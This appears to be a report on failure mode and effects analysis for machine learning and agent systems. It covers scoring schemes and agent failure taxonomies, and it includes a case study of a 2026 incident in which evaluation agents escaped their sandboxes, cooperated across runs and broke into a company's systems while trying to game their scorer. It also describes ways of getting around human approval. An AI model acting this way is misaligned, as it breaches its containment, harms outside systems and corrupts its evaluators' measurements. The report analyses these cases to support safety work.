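The errors in the table aren't equally serious. A vehicle that mistakes a post for a pedestrian slows down unnecessarily, but one that mistakes a pedestrian for a post may drive past too fast and too close. Accuracy counts both errors equally. Suppose two models each classify 500 pedestrians and 500 posts and each make 20 mistakes. Model A reports 2 pedestrians as posts and 18 posts as pedestrians, while model B reports 18 pedestrians as posts and 2 posts as pedestrians. Both are 98% accurate, but model B makes the dangerous mistake nine times as often.

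A confusion table is also easy to check against test results, because developers of classifiers already count confusions of each kind. But ten classes plus "nothing" give 110 confusions, more than most teams could trace one by one, so teams have to group classes that the vehicle treats alike. Position, timing and stability don't appear in the table and need rows of their own.

### Correct outputs that lead to harm

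A list of wrong outputs leaves out dangerous situations where the output is correct. Smith, Denney and Pai addressed this in 2020 with hazard contribution modes, the ways a learned component's output can put the whole system into a hazardous state. Gupta explains in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)* (2020) that these are broader than failure modes because they include cases where the component hasn't failed.

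Smith and colleagues ask whether the output is accurate and whether it is expected, meaning that the component behaved in a similar way during training, validation and calibration. Gupta describes three combinations:

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | Someone has removed some lane markings. The vehicle follows other markings at exactly the right distance and ends up in the wrong lane |
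| Expected, with error | The vehicle misjudges its distance from the lane markings by so much that it leaves the lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An automated aircraft has learned that turning left often avoids a collision. It meets a human pilot who follows the convention of turning right, and they collide |

In the aircraft example, turning left is a reasonable solution to the problem the system learned. The turn is dangerous because of a convention that the training never covered, so a tester who compared the aircraft's choices with the training objective would find nothing wrong.

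The choice of controls depends on whether the behaviour is expected. If developers have already observed it, they can include the warning signs of a hazard in the training and test data and penalize the model during training for exceeding a safety threshold. Unexpected behaviour requires safeguards that work during operation, such as a monitor that detects when the vehicle is leaving its safe limits and a means of disengaging the learned component.

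The scheme assumes that the team can define safe limits for the whole system. Gupta also notes that "normal operating conditions" needs refining before anyone can apply the categories properly. What counts as expected also depends on how much testing the team has done, so the same behaviour can be unexpected for one team and familiar to a more thorough one. The scheme is still useful when listing failure modes. After listing the wrong outputs, the analyst should add a row for "output meets its specification, but the vehicle is in danger" and ask what would have to be true for that to happen.

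### Triggering conditions

A camera-based detector can miss a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun even when the lens is clean, the software runs as intended and the model's weights are the ones the developers tested. Low sun is then a triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a component without any defect behave unsafely. The term comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The older standard ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO 21448 instead covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a component can do.

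A triggering condition does harm only in combination with such a limit and a situation in which the error matters:

```
Low sun ahead                                (triggering condition)
  + detector performs poorly in glare        (functional insufficiency)
        ↓
Pedestrian missing from detector's output    (wrong output)
        ↓
Vehicle doesn't brake                        (hazardous behaviour)
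  + pedestrian in the vehicle's path         (situation)
        ↓
Collision
```

An ordinary FMEA works well for a damaged camera, and *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) uses one for that purpose. Low sun won't appear in a list of camera faults, but the analyst can enter it as a cause in the table of output failures. "Missed pedestrian" would then have two rows, one for a cracked lens and one for low sun. The controls for the two rows differ, because a self-test may reveal the crack, but an undamaged camera will pass the test even when low sun causes the model to miss the pedestrian.

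A component classed as "QM" under ISO 26262, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough, can still have SOTIF hazards. The classification is based on the consequences of faults, and a triggering condition doesn't require a fault. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* warns that people often take QM to mean that the component is free from SOTIF hazards too. Some teams therefore don't look for triggering conditions.

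Finding the conditions is harder than recording them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that ISO 21448 suggests analysing the system's architecture for functional insufficiencies but gives no concrete method. Analysts can apply guide words to the surroundings (too much light, too little contrast, an object only partly visible), and they can study accident reports and test failures. Conditions can also cause failures in combination. For example, a detector may work in low sun and on a wet road, but fail when low sun reflects off a wet road. Ten conditions, each present or absent, form 45 pairs, 120 sets of three and 1,024 possible combinations in all. An FMEA that takes one cause at a time will miss most of these, so the team needs tests that vary several conditions together.

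There will be some combinations of conditions that no one thinks of. When a listener at the Torc event asked how the pipeline method covers such unknown conditions in perception systems, a presenter said he didn't claim it finds them all and called it one tool among many. He suggested that going through the pipeline with experts can still reveal some, because the team asks how each mistake in the process might show up on the road.

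### Tracing a missed pedestrian back to the pipeline

Suppose that testers find that a detector often misses pedestrians in low sun. The output table gives the failure mode and its effect on the vehicle, and the triggering condition describes when it happens. The team still has to find out why, and its first idea is likely to be more training data. A presenter at the Torc event warned against settling on that answer too quickly: the training data may be adequate, and the real cause may be a systematic error in the annotations. The pipeline steps provide a list of suspects:

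| Pipeline step | What may have gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Nobody asked for journeys at dawn or dusk | Count the training images with low sun |
| Validate data | An automatic check rejected images with glare as corrupt | Look through the rejected images |
| Label data | Annotators didn't mark pedestrians whom they could barely see | Have other annotators relabel a sample |
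| Preprocess data | Scaling made the pedestrian as white as the glare | View the images after preprocessing |
| Validate model | The test set contained too few such images for anyone to notice | Calculate the results for low sun separately |

Collecting new images at dawn may take months, whereas correcting a faulty filter may take an afternoon. If the filter is at fault, new images won't help, since the filter will reject those too. A control can therefore cause a failure. Schmitt and colleagues recommend automatic checks for outliers in the data, but these can easily reject a rare but genuine scene. The process FMEA should therefore have a row for "check rejects valid data".

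It is also possible that every step went as planned and the camera records too little detail in strong glare for any model to find the pedestrian. In that case, the team has to add another kind of sensor, such as radar, or exclude low sun from the operating conditions.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) analyzes output errors and their causes together. For an example pedestrian detector, it gives a table similar to an FMEA that links each class of error to insufficiencies in the model, their underlying causes, and measures developers can take during design or operation. The paper recommends combining this with a backward analysis that starts from particular failures found in validation, because safety engineers need both analyses to understand what affects the system's safety.

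Testers can also use the pipeline table to decide what to test. If the team discovers that one group of annotators skipped pedestrians who were partly hidden behind parked cars, it can predict that the model will do badly on such pedestrians and test it on a few hundred carefully labelled examples. The team also needs to check the test set's labels, because if the same annotators produced them, the model will be scored as correct when it misses the pedestrians they missed.

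## Listing failure modes of language models and agents

The six failure modes of an object detector all came from one sentence about its function. Nobody can write such a sentence for a general-purpose language model, because its function is whatever the user asks for, so its failure modes depend on the task. For example, a model summarizing a contract can fail by leaving out one of the contract's clauses, but that failure mode doesn't apply when the same model writes a database query.

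The outputs are also harder to sort. A classifier with ten classes can confuse them in a finite number of ways, but free text has no fixed set of classes. Analysts have to use judgement to group wrong answers into categories such as invented facts, omitted conditions and wrong formats, and two teams may well group them differently.

Agents take actions as well as producing text. If an airline gives an agent 12 tools for handling refunds, there are 12⁵, or 248,832, possible sequences of five tool calls, even ignoring the inputs to each call. Nearly all of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but a few are dangerous even though every step looks normal. For example, customers often change their bank details and often ask for refunds, but a thief would change the bank details and then ask for a refund.

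A finished list of failure modes can become incomplete if the agent has memory, because the notes it keeps may change how it behaves even when nobody has changed the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recalls a previous user's health data in a new session.

Narrowing the function helps a great deal. The refund agent's function might be to refund every eligible ticket and no others, in the right amount, to the original account, promptly, and to tell the customer truthfully what it did. Negating each part gives six failure modes, as it did for the detector. Because the agent can also do many things outside its function, the analyst then needs a second pass through the tools, asking what each could do to the wrong target or at the wrong time, though nobody can finish this pass.

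### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues bring some order to the list by sorting failures into four levels. The examples here are invented:

| Level | What goes wrong | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, data, search or software produces a wrong result | The model misreads the fare rules |
| Operational loop | The cycle of observing, planning and acting skips a check or does not stop | A search finds nothing and the agent repeats it 500 times |
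| Agent conduct | An action breaks limits on authority, honesty, privacy or safety | The agent approves a payment above its limit |
| Network and governance | The links between agents, or their supervision, let errors spread | One agent summarizes a case for another and omits an earlier refund |

The loop and conduct levels are easy to confuse. At the loop level, the analyst asks whether the agent's checks and stopping rules ran, and at the conduct level, whether the resulting action was within the agent's authority. An agent can run every check and still overpay if none of them enforces the payment limit. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its permissions as if it were untrusted software.

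At the network level, they cite experiments in which authorization breaches became more common as delegation chains grew longer, even when the agents completed more tasks. Agents built on the same model also tend to fail together.

The levels are most useful for choosing controls, but assigning an incident to a single level can mislead that choice. Pan and colleagues place two well-known incidents mainly at the component level: a Deloitte Australia report with nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The errors began there, but the review of the Deloitte report also failed, since the report reached the government with the false references still in it. An analyst who recorded only the component failure would look for a better model and might leave the review as it was.

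### Four rows of the AI-FMEA table

Pan and colleagues then turn the levels into a table of twelve failure modes, which they call an AI-FMEA. Four of its rows, in simplified wording, cover all four levels:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Component | New users, sensors, policies or documents | Inputs change statistically; errors appear on fixed test cases | Monitor for drift; retest what has changed; handle doubtful cases cautiously |
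| Poisoned or "zombie" memory | Loop | The agent stores information passively; nothing expires and nothing resolves conflicts | The agent reuses stale information; unsupported claims recur | Filter new entries; let old ones expire; block contradictions; track deletions |
| Unsafe action | Loop and conduct | Ambiguous instructions; excess permissions; wrong target; no way to undo | Action outside the task; attempts to read credentials or destroy data | Minimal permissions; independent check before each action; human confirmation; undo |
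| Information loss between agents | Network | Summaries and free-form messages | Quality drops at each handoff; critical facts go missing | Fixed message formats; attached source passages; fewer handoffs |

Syed and colleagues mention an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old". This case fits the row for unsafe actions, with an ambiguous instruction as the cause and the attempt to delete as a visible signal. Minimal permissions do not help if the task requires deleting files. An independent check that confirms only that the agent may delete files will allow the deletion, so the check has to compare each file with the purpose of the task. Human confirmation works only if the person sees which files will be deleted and has time to think. An undo function can restore the files even if these controls fail, provided that somebody notices the loss before the backup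 expires.

The table is only a starting point for an FMEA. It has no column for effects and no severity, occurrence or detection scores, all of which depend on the deployment. Some of its entries are causes rather than failure modes. Drift, for example, is a change in the model's surroundings, and the failure mode is the wrong answer that results. A team that copies "drift" into its own table still has to work out which answers will be wrong and who will act on them.

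### The maintenance assistant, row by row

Pan and colleagues' case of the maintenance assistant and the outdated procedure is a good test for such a table. Suppose that revision 4 of the procedure halves the force for tightening a pump's bolts, because the old value cracked the housing, but the assistant finds revision 3. With these invented details, the FMEA might look like this:

| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Existing control | Does it catch the error? |
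|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: finds the passage that best matches the question | Returns a superseded procedure | Revision 3 matches the question's wording better | Test searches, scored for relevance | No, the passage is relevant |
| Language model: answers from the passage | Calls the procedure current without evidence | The passage carries no revision status | Compare the instructions with the passage | No, they agree |
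| Technician: carries out the procedure | Follows a superseded procedure | The answer cites a real document and looks complete | Technician reads the answer before starting | No, nothing on the screen looks wrong |

The effect is the same in every row: the technician cracks the housing. Three controls are in place and all of them pass. The row that would have caught the error belongs to none of the three parts:

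| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Control | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document handover: brings new revisions into the searchable collection | Old revision remains searchable | Nobody has the job of removing it | Compare the collection with the register of current procedures every night | Yes |

An analyst who starts from a list of parts can easily miss this row, because no part ensures that the procedure the technician receives is the one in force today. The row is easier to find if the analyst writes down the function of the whole chain, "the technician receives the procedure in force today", and asks which part ensures each phrase.

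Three rows of Pan and colleagues' table come close to describing this failure. The row for unsupported generation lists missing citations and contradictions with sources as signals, but this answer has a citation and agrees with its source. A strict checker might still object to the word "current", which the passage doesn't support. The row for drift lists changed document collections among the causes, and a fixed test question about the bolts would reveal the error if someone had updated the expected answer for revision 4. The row for zombie memory describes the problem best, if the analyst treats a document collection as memory. Its control of blocking contradictions would work only if the collection also contained revision 4, so that the two revisions could conflict.

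### How other lists came about

Several other lists appeared in 2025 and 2026, based on different kinds of evidence. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen failure modes in three groups: reasoning, input and context, and system and operation. They come from the research literature, and nine of the descriptions cite the same study of multi-agent systems. Vinay includes ordinary engineering problems that other lists omit. For example, a company may switch to a weaker model to save money, which lowers accuracy without triggering any alert. The abstract mentions "version drift" as one of the fifteen, but none of the headings names it.

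Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote for organizations that control all the agents they use. They select six failure modes that they consider especially important:

- An agent's erratic errors spread through the network.
- Messages between agents lose or distort information.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
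- Agents agree with one another's mistakes instead of checking them.
- Agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know or intend.
- Agents pursue individually sensible goals that produce a bad result together.

Reid and colleagues leave the organization to assess severity, because it depends on how the system is used. They also set aside hostile agents and give little weight to deception, because they think most current risks to organizations come from models that are not capable enough.

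Microsoft's "red team", which attacks the company's own AI products, produced a longer list. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected agents. They list 27 failure modes with effects and sample scenarios but no scores, and note that the list is not exhaustive. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team started with failures from its own tests, had other departments review them and then interviewed outside practitioners.

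Microsoft's list is also the only one of the three with a published revision based on later tests. In June 2026, after twelve months of further test attacks on deployed agents, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes and reported that the tests had confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others. The testers' most consistently successful method was to get around human approval, either by tiring people out with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Microsoft therefore recommends generating the approval message from the tool calls instead of the agent's description of them.

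Red-team tests are better evidence than judgement alone, but because they imitate attacks, they mostly find what attackers can do. Six of the seven additions involve manipulating an agent or its tools, and the seventh, an agent that reveals how it works, matters mainly because it helps an attacker. Reid and colleagues' list has the opposite bias. If one agent passes false information to another, an analyst using their list would look for a misunderstanding, while an analyst using Microsoft's would look for an intruder. The two explanations call for different controls, so an FMEA needs a row for each.

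The lists also differ in what they include as failure modes. Bryan and colleagues treat "agent misalignment" (an agent pursuing a purpose that its user or creator did not want) as an effect of other failures, while Syed and colleagues treat alignment failures as failure modes. Bryan and colleagues include harm to people and organizations, such as a company losing the knowledge to do its own bookkeeping, but Reid and colleagues concentrate on interactions between agents.

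Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because they share sources and people. Microsoft reports that Bryan and a colleague from the red team also served on the expert review board for a list of ten agent failure modes from OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security. A team can use the lists like guide words, asking whether each failure could happen in its own system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it.

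### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 can serve as a test of these lists because it happened after they were compiled. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have had no access to the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped the sandboxes and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

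OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get passing marks on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they were wrong about what the scorer checked.

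The numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

Pan and colleagues' table has a row that fits the incident closely. Its failure mode is "evaluation-containment failure", its causes include reduced safeguards and unintended routes out of the test, and its controls include a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation. But they published it in September 2026 and cite the incident, so the row is hindsight. The lists from before July do less well:

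| What went wrong | Nearest earlier entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents acted on systems outside the test | "Insufficient isolation" (Bryan and colleagues) | Well, although the sample scenario involves an attacker |
| Agents pursued a passing mark instead of the task | "Failure to follow task constraints" (Vinay) | Partly: it covers drifting from the user's aim, but the examples are minor |
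| Agents in separate runs found one another and cooperated | None | Reid and colleagues consider agents that work together by design |
| Staff saw warning signs and let the evaluation continue | None | Bryan and colleagues recommend timely monitoring but have no failure mode for ignoring it |

Bryan and colleagues also list a failure mode that requires no attacker, in which an agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. Their example is an agent that deletes a database's existing records to make room for new ones. A team that had read this entry together with "insufficient isolation" could have predicted that an agent might leave its test environment in order to pass the test.

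A broad heading seems to fit almost any incident once the outcome is known, so it is easy to give the lists too much credit. An entry is useful only if it would have led a team to ask a specific question, such as whether agents in separate sandboxes share any service. Reid and colleagues assumed that weak models were the main problem, which would have directed attention away from this incident, where the models could find unknown weaknesses in software, though they did advise readers to follow research on deception as models improved.

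### Not listed, or listed and scored low

Better prompts and more varied analysts may help a team find failure modes that nobody listed. If somebody listed a failure mode but considered it minor, the team needs to reconsider its scores instead.

The escape from the sandbox belongs to the latter kind. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI states that the test environment's controls were meant to prevent unauthorized network activity and contact with prohibited destinations. It had also seen the problem happen in late May, when an internal team observed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

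These decisions show how seriously OpenAI took the risk, even without a scored table. By June 27, nobody who knew about the earlier events could have scored its occurrence as very low, and the alarm had gone off, so detection had worked. OpenAI mainly misjudged the severity. When agents overloaded the shared service in early July, OpenAI took it offline, repaired the known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on July 7. Within two days, agents had found another way out. OpenAI had treated the weakness in the service as the failure mode, when it was one cause among several. The actual failure mode, agents looking for a way out when they could not solve a task, remained after the repair.

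The cooperation between agents is harder to classify, because it was missing from the published lists but OpenAI had a chance to add it in May. The people who saw it were not those who made decisions in July, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If an observed failure mode is never added to the table, the effect is the same as if nobody had thought of it.

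OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Its own account gives reasons to doubt that these events were rare or unexpected. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so tasks that looked impossible were common. These 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. During the main model's training, agents had also received rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and such probing became more frequent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release.

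In a later test, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. An occurrence score from an FMEA of ChatGPT would therefore have been far too low for the evaluation, even with the same model.

Even a complete list might not have revealed the danger, because an FMEA takes one fault at a time. In an FMEA of the evaluation, the ingredients of the incident might have looked like this:

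| Failure mode or condition | Effect if considered alone | Effect in combination |
|---|---|---|
| A task has no solution | The score understates the model's ability | The agent looks for another way to pass |
| An agent keeps trying for a very long time | Higher computing costs | The agent has time to find a weakness |
| Separate agents use a shared service | None | One agent's discovery reaches hundreds of others |

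None of the entries in the middle column would receive a high severity score. The number of agents also matters. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out and 1,000 agents try independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected number of escapes is one if the agents cannot communicate, but if they can, a single success may let all 1,000 escape. For every row about an agent, the analyst should also ask what would happen if many copies did the same thing at once and could share what they found.

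## Scoring and ranking failure modes

With its failure modes listed, the team has to score and rank them. The Bern table is a useful one to work through because Mercolli and colleagues score the imaging model and the physicians who read its output on the same scale. The scale, like the rest of their method, comes from *TG 100 report* (Huq and colleagues, 2016), by a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM):

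| Rank | O: how often the failure happens | D: share of failures that go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | under 1% | 10% |
| 8 | under 2% | 15% |
| 9 | under 5% | 20% |
| 10 | over 5% | over 20% |

Severity runs from 1 (no effect) through 4 (a minor error in the radiation dose) to 10 (a catastrophe).

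### The Bern scores

The Bern table covers two steps of the process map, the AI system and the physicians' decision. Sorted by RPN, its rows are:

| RPN | Step | Failure mode | Cause | O | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | AI system | Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 120 | Physicians | Faulty interpretation | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 120 | Physicians | Faulty interpretation | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 |
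| 120 | Physicians | Wrong treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 40 | Physicians | Faulty interpretation | Poor reading conditions | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 40 | Physicians | Wrong treatment | Faulty prescription | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | AI system | Faulty model prediction | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | Physicians | Wrong treatment decision | Miscommunication | 2 | 10 | 1 |
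| 20 | Physicians | Wrong treatment | Faulty application | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 16 | AI system | Faulty data transfer | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | AI system | Faulty data transfer | Wrong data format | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | AI system | Faulty model prediction | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Mercolli and colleagues score hardware failure 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it, but it might delay the patient's treatment. They score improper input 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 because the hospital's systems are unlikely to send the model the wrong kind of scan, and the output would probably look wrong if they did.

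The non-robust model has the highest RPN in the table, 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. A hospital that knows nothing about a model's robustness, certification or inner workings has to assume the model is unreliable. It might leave tumours unmarked, which could lead to the wrong treatment (S = 8) without anyone noticing (D = 10). Mercolli and colleagues keep O at 3 because they expect no deliberate attacks and assume the scans are the kind the model was built for.

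An occurrence score (O) of 3 is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the model is unreliable. On Huq and colleagues' scale, 3 means one failure in 2,000 cases, which is a low rate to assume for an untested model. A hospital that took "unreliable" literally would set O to 10, which would raise the risk priority number (RPN) to 800.

Mercolli and colleagues score the physician misled by faulty AI output at O × S × D = 6 × 10 × 2 = 120. They give no reasons, and two of the scores look doubtful. An O of 6 means up to 0.5% of cases, but the three causes of faulty output in the same table add up to only 0.08% (0.01% + 0.05% + 0.02%). Faulty output can't mislead physicians more often than it occurs, which would make O about 4. A D of 2 means that 99.8% of these misreadings come to light in time, but a misled physician has by definition not noticed the error, so someone else would have to catch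 it. The row would score 80 with O at 4, or 600 with O still at 6 and D at 10.

The severity scores also have problems. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* advises giving the same severity to causes with the same effect on the patient, but the three causes of "faulty AI output" have severities of 5, 8 and 5. These scores make sense only if the outputs differ. A broken computer produces no output, whereas a non-robust model produces a normal-looking result with a tumour missing. These should be separate failure modes. The seven rows for the physicians' step all have a severity of 10 because they share the effect "patient damage". Huq and colleagues avoid this by separating "wrong" doses (5 to 8) from "very wrong" ones (9 or 10).

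In the preprint of *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) warn readers not to use the paper's scores as a reference for a real FMEA.

### What a detection score of 10 means

The preprint and the 2024 journal article define the top of the detection scale differently. In the article, D = 10 means that staff detect at most 20% of failures. In the preprint, as in Huq and colleagues, it means that more than 20% go undetected. If a reviewer catches 70% of a model's errors, the correct score is therefore 10, but a reader of the article would choose a lower one. The article also defines the bottom of the scale as detection in at least "0.99%" of cases, which must be a slip, since D = 1 means that staff catch 99.99%.

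Both papers follow Huq and colleagues in scoring the first round as if no quality checks existed, so that existing checks don't bias the team. The preprint describes the missed tumour as a case in which no experienced specialist reviews the images before treatment, so the score of 10 applies to a process without that review. In a second round, the team can lower D if, for example, two physicians must sign off on each decision. Lowering the RPN from 240 to 120 would require D = 5, so the physicians would have to catch 98% of the model's errors.

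### What goes wrong when teams multiply ranks

Bowles (2003), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*, objected that the three scores are only ranks. A 6 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. On Huq and colleagues' scale, raising O from 3 to 6 doubles the RPN, but the failure becomes ten times as frequent. Raising D from 1 to 2 also doubles the RPN, but twenty times as many failures go undetected.

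This can put two rows in the wrong order. Suppose that they have the same severity:

| | O × D | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: O = 5, D = 5 | 25 | at most 0.2% × 2% = 0.004% |
| Row 2: O = 10, D = 2 | 20 | more than 5% × 0.2% = 0.01% |

Row 1 gets the higher RPN, although undetected failures are at least 2.5 times as common in row 2. Huq and colleagues note that their scales are closer to logarithmic than linear. Adding ranks on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, and the sums (10 for row 1 and 12 for row 2) put the rows in the right order.

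The RPN is also much coarser than its range of 1 to 1,000 suggests. Only 120 of those values can occur, and none are between 900 and 1,000. Many different combinations of S, O and D give the same RPN. For example, 24 combinations give an RPN of 120, which appears in three rows of the Bern table.

The best-known complaint is that the RPN can rank a catastrophe below a minor failure. A row with S = 10, O = 2 and D = 2 has an RPN of 40, while one with 4 for all three scores has 64. On Huq and colleagues' scale, the catastrophe occurs undetected once in 2.5 million cases and the minor failure once in 100,000, which is 25 times as often. The RPN's order is therefore right only if the catastrophe is less than 25 times as bad. Few people would say that of a death and a small dose error, but the RPN treats a 10 as only two and a half times as bad as a 4.

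### Alternatives to the RPN

In their joint 2019 FMEA handbook, the American and German car industries replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of S, O and D. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must take action or record why the existing controls are enough.

The handbook defines its ranks for cars, so applying Action Priority to the Bern scores is only an illustration, but it changes the order a great deal. The non-robust model, with an RPN of 240, gets medium priority. The physician misled by faulty AI output gets high priority and the physician's own error gets low priority, although both have an RPN of 120. Action Priority avoids multiplication, but it still depends on the same ranks, and if a team has sixty high-priority rows, it doesn't order them. It also doesn't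 always place a catastrophic failure above a milder one, since the 10, 2, 2 row and the 4, 4, 4 row both get low priority.

Other teams leave out detection and use only severity and occurrence. *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac* uses a matrix of these two scores for a radiation therapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner. For severities from 6 to 10, the risk is high if S and O add up to 12 or more. Severities of 9 and 10 count as at least medium risk even when O is 1. This makes the 10, 2 row high risk and the 4, 4 row low risk, as most people would expect. However, all seven rows for the physicians' step in the Bern table are high risk under this matrix, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

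Leaving out detection (D) makes sense when the team is deciding which tests to run. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a* describes an analysis of tests for radiation therapy machines in which O'Daniel dropped D, reasoning that nobody would detect a failure without the test. But a hospital that relies on physicians to catch a model's errors needs to know how many they catch, so it can't drop D.

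A team can also rank the same failure modes with several methods. *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice* applies a risk matrix, the RPN and Action Priority to one breast cancer treatment procedure. Failure modes whose priority depends on the method are worth discussing before the team settles on a ranking.

### Occurrence scores for a model

Huq and colleagues' occurrence scale suits radiation therapy, in which a failure in 5% of treatments would be intolerable, but many models fail much more often than that. Claude Opus 5, which failed in a third of its runs on Li and colleagues' office tasks, would get the maximum score of 10, as would a model that failed in 6%. Cutting the failure rate from 40% to 6% would therefore not change the RPN.

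A single score also averages over inputs with very different error rates. Suppose 95% of a hospital's scans are sharp and 5% are blurred because the patient moved, and the model misses a reportable tumour in 0.1% of the sharp scans and 8% of the blurred ones. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.495%, so O is 6. If each group has its own row, O is 4 for sharp scans and 10 for blurred ones.

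After splitting the row, the team has to state what each rate is a percentage of. The model misses a tumour in 8% of blurred scans, which would score 10, but these misses make up only 0.4% of all scans, which would score 6. The team needs the 8% to judge the risk to a patient with a blurred scan and the 0.4% to estimate the total number of errors. If it uses only percentages of all scans, it can make any problem look small by dividing it into enough rows. Splitting the 0.4% into ten rows of 0.04%, for example, would give each row a score of no more than 3.

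Measured failure rates are better than guesses, and for machines they may already exist. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient* calculates occurrence from 16,855 tests on 11 radiation therapy machines. Its detection scores still depend on judgement. The experts gave a monthly test a detection score of 4 and a weekly test a 2, because weekly tests happen four to five times as often. Testing more often shortens the time a fault stays hidden, as with the backup pump, but it doesn't help with faults the test can't reveal. For example, running the same benchmark on a model every week won't uncover errors on inputs that the benchmark lacks.

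### Detection scores need a named check

"Physician reviews the result" isn't enough to support a detection score. The team has to know what share of this particular kind of error the review catches. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, estimate that share from two successive checks of the same radiation therapy plans. If there are N errors and each check catches a share c of those it meets, the first check finds N₁ = N × c and the second finds N₂ = (N − N₁) × c. It follows that

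c = 1 − N₂ / N₁ and N = N₁ / c.

In one clinic, a first check of 2,358 treatment plans found 8 dose calculation errors, and a second check found 2 more. Assuming the two checks were equally effective, each caught about 75% of the errors that reached it, and there were about 11 errors in all, or 0.5% of plans. An error had about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) of passing both checks. These rates correspond to scores of about 6 for both occurrence (O) and detectability (D), whereas a panel of experts had estimated 4.4 and 4.7.

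The catch rate varied with the kind of error. A single check caught 84% of wrong prescriptions, which gives a detection score of D = 8, but three checks would bring D below 3. The first check caught every recorded case of a wrong target dose, so a second check caught no more. Giving "plan review" one detection score for all errors would therefore be wrong for most of them.

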